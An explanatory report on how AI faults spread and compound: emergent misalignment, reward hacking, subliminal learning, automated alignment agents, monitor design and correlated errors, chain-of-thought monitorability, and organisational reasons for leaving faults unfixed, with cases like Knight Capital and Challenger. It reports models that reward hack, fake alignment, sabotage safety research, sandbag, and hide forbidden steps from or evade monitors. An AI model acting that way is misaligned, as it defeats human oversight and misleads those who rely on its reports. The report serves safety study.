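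Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. A developer who tested the model with only ordinary questions would have concluded that it was safe.

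Dubiński and colleagues found a similar weakness in the control with a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when they presented the questions as class material, though GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Further training on good examples worked much better. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its misalignment rate was about 0.4%, even with the Python instruction.

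### From cheating to sabotage

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a fault developers might introduce by accident could have similar effects. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training in which those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned.

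Anthropic's researchers prevented most of the broader misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated with this method. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, closing the loopholes and making safety training more varied also worked. Dubiński and colleagues add that later safety training left some misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

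Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, provide the clearest independent replication. They told Llama-3.3-70B about two ways to cheat and trained it five times under each condition, including a control that used the same problems with the loopholes closed. They then ran three kinds of test. In the first, an automated auditor called Petri put the model through 101 scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In the third, it could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking the law to gain more influence.

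Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models that cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, while models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as those that had never learned to. The score averages several different measures, so it doesn't mean that a model misbehaved in 25% to 36% of its conversations.

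The researchers then tried to give the model permission to cheat in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher, from 0.37 to 0.55. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without breaking its existing association between cheating and bad behaviour, and may have strengthened that association. So developers can't assume that a model's stated beliefs will predict the effects of later training.

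Permitting bad behaviour during training also has limits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that told it to do so. The model seemed safe without that prompt, but with it, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It did so 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) also found that complex bad habits may require detailed prompts to inoculate against. This is a problem because developers often don't know in advance which habit a flawed reward will teach.

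Other replications have produced weaker results or none. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming tasks with three loopholes. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models consistently cheated but only sometimes became misaligned, with overall misalignment rates of about 4% to 12% in the strongest cases. Jose and Stastny note that the institute found no measurable benefit from giving the models permission to cheat. This is hard to interpret, since there was little misalignment to prevent.

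Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a much more varied set of programming tasks and let the models discover the loopholes. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, yet both models scored near zero on most of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, and the one exception was already present before training. Telling a model that cheating was evil and then rewarding it for cheating made no difference. Both models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code, so they weren't immune to broad misalignment.

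Yudelson and Ivanov offer two possible explanations for their result. They suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks, whereas a model that sees only a few loopholes, or is first given documents about reward hacking, may learn to regard itself as a cheat. They also say that their training may have been too weak to produce broad misbehaviour. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and went unpublished. If so, the published results overstate how common it is.

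Although the replications failed, a narrower problem remains. After training, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 tried to cheat more often in environments they had never seen, though mainly in ones that resembled their training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that GPT-OSS models trained on one set of exploits used new ones more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how repeated training could turn a local shortcut into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. OpenAI has seen o3 and newer models reason increasingly about rewards and oversight during some of their training. Such reasoning could help a model cheat, but by itself it isn't evidence of a harmful goal.

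Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI tested whether rewarding traits such as truthfulness in a few subjects would improve a model elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports improvement on 44 of 53 benchmarks, although only a small part of the training data targeted these traits. The same tendency to generalise that makes a narrow fault dangerous may therefore make some faults easier to repair.

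### Can a model pass its faults to the next one?

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this could transfer a trait between models even when the text seemed unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then chooses cats more often than it did before.

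If a preference for cats can pass from teacher to student in this way, a harmful trait might too, and nobody would find it by reading the data. But the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the model both were built from. A laboratory that trains each new model on text from a closely related one therefore has more reason to worry than a laboratory that uses text from an unrelated model.

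Nief and colleagues found further limits. They trained their student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of weights and trains only those, leaving the original ones unchanged. With the right number of additional weights, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt the model had seen in training. The effect was weak or absent with too few or too many additional weights, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

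This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for faults to pass from one model to another, at least in the open-weight models that Nief and colleagues could examine. Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. A preference for an animal is also a much simpler trait than a tendency to deceive.

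A fault in one model can reach a later model in more ordinary ways, because developers use models to write training data, look for loopholes and judge results. If a model that judges answers overlooks a trick, it will reward the next model for using that trick. A model that writes training software may introduce a bug that makes safety training less effective.

The share of AI development done by AI is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose a model makes 10,000 changes to the software that trains its successor, and reviewers miss a harmful fault in one of every 1,000 changes, so that ten faults reach the successor. If the model did more of the work at the same quality, it would add more faults, but people would have made some mistakes in that work too. The faults compound only if a faulty successor introduces more faults than its predecessor did, or is worse at catching them. To know whether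 this was happening, a laboratory would need to measure how many faults survive review in each generation.

### Using AI researchers to repair faults

AI systems that work on their successors can also remove faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in data. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one processor for about 30 minutes.

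The study was designed to avoid the kind of incomplete reward that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had warned about. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would score 60% with an ordinary average but zero with the geometric mean, so the agents couldn't sacrifice one benchmark for the others. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. In a separate experiment where agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

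The leading method for each of the ten problems improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the misbehaviour in Petri's longer conversations. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems, though this is only weak evidence of its alignment in other respects.

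Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the winning method works. The comparison shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, but not that they have better ideas.

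The agents had their own incentive failures. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. That model was also a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some.

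The larger limitation is that the study covered problems researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research lack clear tests, so AI agents doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then trust a model they had failed to align.

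Suppose a model has ten faults, and existing tests can measure eight of them. If repairs reduce the number of measurable faults by 40% in each generation while the number of unmeasurable faults grows by 20%, about six faults remain after five generations, five of them unmeasurable. The model would look almost completely repaired on the tests.

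## When does weak monitoring let a failure grow?

### Growth against detection lag

Tests before release miss some faults, so developers and their customers also monitor agents as they work. Whether monitoring keeps a failure small depends on how fast the failure grows and how long people take to find and stop it.

Suppose other agents copy a bad decision by the shop's refund agent, and the number of bad decisions doubles every hour. After four hours there are 16 times as many, and after a day about 17 million times as many (2^24). In general, a failure that doubles every d hours and runs for L hours grows by a factor of 2^(L/d).

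Frequent checks help far more against a failure that multiplies than against one that adds up. If a manager checks every four hours instead of once a day, the worst case for a failure that doubles every hour shrinks by a factor of about a million. For an agent that overpays at a steady rate, it shrinks by a factor of six. Slowing the growth can help as much as checking more often. A failure that doubles every six hours grows only 16-fold in a day, the same growth that hourly doubling produces in four hours.

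The doubling stops when the shop runs out of claims. A failure that starts with one bad decision and can spread to at most 10,000 will reach that limit in its fourteenth hour. A manager who checks once a day may find that all 10,000 decisions are already bad, while one who checks every four hours will find at most 16 bad decisions.

A failure also keeps growing after the first alarm. Suppose a failure doubles every hour. A monitor takes an hour to raise an alarm, and staff then take an hour to read it, an hour to work out what is wrong and an hour to stop the agents. An instant monitor would save only the first hour, so the failure would still grow eightfold. Some developers try to shorten the later stages. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors internal use of the model, which it released in September 2026, with a system that pages people who can stop the work.

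### Too many alarms

Even an accurate monitor can raise more alarms than people can read. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, of which ten are harmful. The company's monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It classifies 99.9% of runs correctly, but it will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which only nine or ten will be real.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. If its staff can review only 200 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about two of the ten harmful runs (19%), even though the monitor flags 95% of them.

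Because harmful runs are so rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all ten harmful runs, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. If it caught no more than it does now but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless runs instead of 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 12 would be real.

The company could also use a second, slower monitor to check only the flagged runs. If it catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will pass on about nine real alarms and ten false ones, which one person could review in a morning. But this assumes that the second monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If both monitors wrongly flag the same odd but harmless runs, most of the false alarms will still reach the reviewer.

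### Knight Capital's unread warnings

A warning can also fail because nobody is assigned to read it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trades. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

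In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old trading program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The old program could also no longer stop when an order was complete, because Knight had moved the function that told it so in 2005 and had not tested the program afterwards.

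Starting at about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The company therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the disastrous trading began.

After the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into millions, which led to more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw immediately that unexpected positions were building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Within 45 minutes Knight had built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without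 owning. At that average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

Noticing the problem early did not help much, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

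Most of this loss was additive, because Power Peg kept repeating the same mistake. The failure compounded only when the mistaken repair spread it to more servers. The SEC found that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for acting on the emails, could have prevented the whole event. OpenAI also missed alarms in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The alarm that failed silently

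On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on an alarm system that had stopped working. They took its silence to mean that the grid was healthy. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. Such software can be set up to give a warning if it fails, but FirstEnergy's was not. At 2:41 the server running it failed, and the server's programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm software was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The company had prepared for a hardware failure, but the backup ran the same faulty software.

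Both server failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's technical staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians believed they had fixed the problem because their checks showed every program running. They hadn't told the control room about the failures, and they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

Meanwhile, between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned with signs of trouble, but when a neighbouring utility reported that one line had briefly cut out, the operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing. At 3:42, some 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, the technicians first heard that the alarms had stopped working. The repair required a full restart, which the operators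 decided against because it would have left them with still less information while the grid was precarious.

The Midwest ISO, which coordinated the regional grid, provided a second layer of monitoring, but it failed at the same time as FirstEnergy's, for largely separate reasons. Its operators received signals from FirstEnergy's equipment but had to look up which line each signal referred to. They missed the alarms and discovered the first line failure only that evening, after the blackout. The ISO's software for estimating the state of the grid was also working badly, partly because it lacked correct information about a failed line in another company's area.

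The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The newspaper's *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Trees brought down the lines, but because the alarms were silent, operators lost the time in which they could have cut power to a small area to save a large one.

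### When monitors miss the same things

FirstEnergy's backup server shows why a second safeguard may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same run 1% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the records both read. That cause makes both miss the same 2% of harmful runs. Each monitor also misses 8% for its own reasons, and those misses coincide in 0.64% of runs (0.08 × 0.08). In total, both monitors miss the same run about 2.6% of the time, rather than 1%.

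If n monitors each miss a share q of harmful runs, and a fraction β of those misses have a cause common to all the monitors, then the share of harmful runs that all n monitors miss is about βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

| Number of monitors | No shared misses | A tenth shared | A fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

When monitors share a fifth of their misses, a third monitor barely helps, and adding more can never bring the combined miss rate below 2%. Making two monitors different enough that they share only a tenth of their misses helps more than adding a third of the same kind.

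The size of β therefore matters a great deal when AI models monitor AI agents, which is already common practice. OpenAI, for example, has used its own GPT-5.4 to watch its coding agents (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). No published study seems to have measured β for such monitors, but two studies from 2025 show that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

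*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

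Buying the monitor from a different company made only a modest difference in this study. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the smaller set and 7 points more often in the larger one. Accuracy had a bigger effect in the smaller set, where more accurate models had more errors in common even if different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

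These shared errors distort judgement. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overrating was often especially large for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

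Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, their similarity score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and 100%. The researchers refined this basic measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

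Researchers asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

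Neither result translates directly into a value for β. Kim and colleagues' main measure considers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model's error coincides with another's. A monitor also usually has a different job from the agent it watches. If an agent deletes a folder because it wrongly believes nobody needs it, a similar model may share that belief and approve the deletion. If the agent breaks a rule it can state correctly, the monitor only has to recognise the breach, and shared gaps in knowledge matter less. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations, not causes, and that their similarity measure relied on multiple-choice tests. Both studies used models much weaker than today's. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't show how much protection a second AI monitor adds.

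In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods for making a model safe. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. On their analysis, the same five conditions threaten all three: very high or suddenly rising capabilities, models that learn early on to pretend to be aligned, emergent misalignment, tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and safety training that generalises badly to new situations. A developer who used all three methods might therefore have much less protection than their number suggests.

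Other combinations look better in theory. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the model's answers. Dung and Mai think the two methods together could cover almost all the conditions, but nobody had shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. The methods with the fewest weaknesses would be costly or produce less capable systems, so companies have a reason to avoid them.

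Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring. A condition that could make either of two methods fail won't necessarily make both fail on the same occasion, so counting shared conditions doesn't give the probability of a joint failure. The count is more useful for choosing which combinations of methods to test.

### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can't raise an alarm until the agent has done something. If it can also read the chain of thought, it may find a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. Monitoring both can also catch more harmful runs. If an action monitor and a reasoning monitor each miss 10% of harmful runs, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the reasoning becomes less informative and its monitor misses half, together they miss 5%.

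In a 2025 position paper, Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, argued that the chain of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recalled the argument when OpenAI released Astra. Monitoring the chain of thought is fragile because models write out their reasoning mainly to get better answers, and the text is not guaranteed to include everything that affected a decision. A model may not need to write out its reasoning for an easy task, even a harmful one. Changes in training or design can also unintentionally make the text less informative.

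Astra provides the clearest evidence so far that this can happen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of this decrease: Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack reports that the system card calls the decrease "substantial". Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to the trade publication Forkast.

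OpenAI tested Astra with and without pressure to evade monitoring. Under pressure, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that it hid reasoning in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These tests don't measure how often Astra would evade monitors without being told to.

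OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a model can also receive fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder to see. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 90 cases, while Astra received 45 flags. If the monitor also caught 90% of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 50 times and five cases went unnoticed. If it caught only 45%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol, and 55 cases went unnoticed.

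The flags alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Other OpenAI tests favour Astra, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised limits, though a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

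For now, a developer can still combine the chain of thought with a record of the agent's commands and messages, as OpenAI does. But Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts mainly feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily as concerned that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

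## Why do organisations leave known faults in place?

### Who pays for the damage

A company may leave a known fault in place because it would bear only part of the resulting damage. Suppose a pause to repair an AI system costs $10 million and would avert a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage. The expected saving is $20 million, twice the cost of the pause. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, its own expected saving is $4 million, which is $6 million less than the pause would cost, so it has a financial reason to keep the system running.

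Economists call damage that falls on others an externality. In this example, the company will pause only if it expects to bear more than half the damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Compounding failures probably weaken that incentive further, because harm that has passed through several systems is harder to trace to the company where it began.

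Underestimating the risk can lead to the same decision. A manager who puts the chance of damage at 0.1% instead of 1% sees an expected saving of only $2 million, and would carry on even if the company had to pay for all the damage.

### A race to build the first system

Competition gives organisations another reason to leave a fault in place, because a rival may get ahead while they pause to fix it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

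A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1 in n races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. More rivals therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

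Knowing more about the race usually raises the risk as well. With e at 1 and μ at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without that knowledge, it has to allow for the possibility that the cut would raise the risk without affecting who wins. If hostility between the teams (e) falls to 0.5, the risk for two fully informed teams drops from 42% to 23%.

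Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to the rule that more rivals mean more risk. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

The model leaves out much of how a real industry works. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can't respond to each other, make agreements or learn from small accidents. It also assumes that safety always slows teams down, although in practice a more reliable product may also sell better. The model doesn't include people outside the race, so the externality in the opening example would add to the risks in the table.

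### When rivals might hold back

Models in which companies can respond to each other sometimes give more hopeful results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, endless racing makes sense for neither, and the leader pauses until safety catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

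Selfish firms may restrain themselves without any law if they are frightened enough. But if neither firm expects a small fault to ruin it, the risk looks low, and the model predicts that firms race when risk is low.

The two models also differ on how information affects competition. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, nobody can respond, so information only intensifies the competition. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond is probably more realistic, since AI companies watch each other closely and change their plans. But companies may be able to hide more in future. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have growing reasons to keep their most advanced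 systems for internal use, where these can speed up the company's own research with little outside scrutiny.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons why laboratories race. Each bears only part of the risk its speed creates, and they are competing for commercial leadership. In the main scenario, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise their combined profits, would extend that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

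The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. These figures therefore aren't forecasts, and the model can't prove that competition causes racing. It is more useful for showing how far a laboratory's interests can differ from the industry's.

Gan adds the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard and asks how much a month's delay must reduce it before a laboratory will accept the delay. Three laboratories acting together would accept a reduction of 0.0025. A laboratory racing two others would need 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 makes up for the wait itself, 0.005 is needed because the laboratory bears only a third of the risk it adds, and 0.075 is needed because delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the market. A repair that took a month and reduced the hazard by 0.05 would achieve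 twenty times the reduction the group needs to justify the delay, but no laboratory in the race would choose to make it.

If the assumed risk of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a racing laboratory's threshold falls to 0.017, and on average the contest accounts for less than half of the extra risk. In both cases, the laboratories race faster than they would under a common rule.

Restraint by one laboratory helps only a little in this model. If one slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power devoted to research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could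 also use the findings.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry changes people's behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game could make unsafe choices that raised their own risk of a setback. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain those choices, which also depended on fear of falling behind, reactions to the opponent and habits formed early in the game. This suggests that a race can make cautious people take risks, though a simple game can't show how a company's managers would behave.

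### When a breach becomes normal

In all these models, someone weighs a risk and decides to take it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

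The space shuttle's O-rings were not meant to be damaged in flight, but engineers found damage after the second mission, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved more flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. When later flights produced worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

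Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, but years of pressure to keep flying shaped what they regarded as an acceptable risk. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned against flying in the cold, but they couldn't prove it was unsafe, and their managers overruled them.

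A run of harmless breaches is weak evidence of safety. If skipping a check has a 5% chance of causing serious harm each time, a team still has about a 36% chance of skipping it 20 times without serious harm. Standards can also slip without anyone making a reckless decision. If a team always accepts up to 10% more damage than last time, the increases compound, and the accepted level can more than double in eight steps.

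Making a company pay for all the damage it causes can correct an externality, and would change the company's decision in the opening example, but it does much less if staff sincerely believe there is no danger. Such staff need a limit that stays fixed despite past successes, or a reviewer who hasn't grown used to the breaches.

AI agents could speed up this process because they can produce thousands of harmless breaches a day. If a shop's staff have closed 500 alerts about split refunds without finding a loss, they will probably close the next one quickly. OpenAI's decision not to stop an evaluation run, in the events surrounding the Hugging Face break-in, may be an example. But establishing the gradual drift that Vaughan documented would require more than a single decision, namely records of earlier breaches that staff had noticed and accepted.

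### Work that nobody measures

Bonuses can produce neglect even when everyone understands the risk. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an engineer on a flat salary is willing to work 40 hours a week and spends 30 writing software and 10 checking it, as the company asks. The company can count new features but can't easily measure careful checking. If it introduces a bonus for each feature, every hour spent checking reduces the bonus the engineer could earn. If both kinds of work are equally tiring, the engineer will spend all 40 hours writing.

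A larger bonus can't solve this problem. Holmström and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured work is essential, and the worker can move effort freely between tasks, the best contract of the kind they studied has no bonus. That contract relies on people's willingness to do some of the work without extra pay. A machine rewarded only for speed has the same problem but lacks that willingness.

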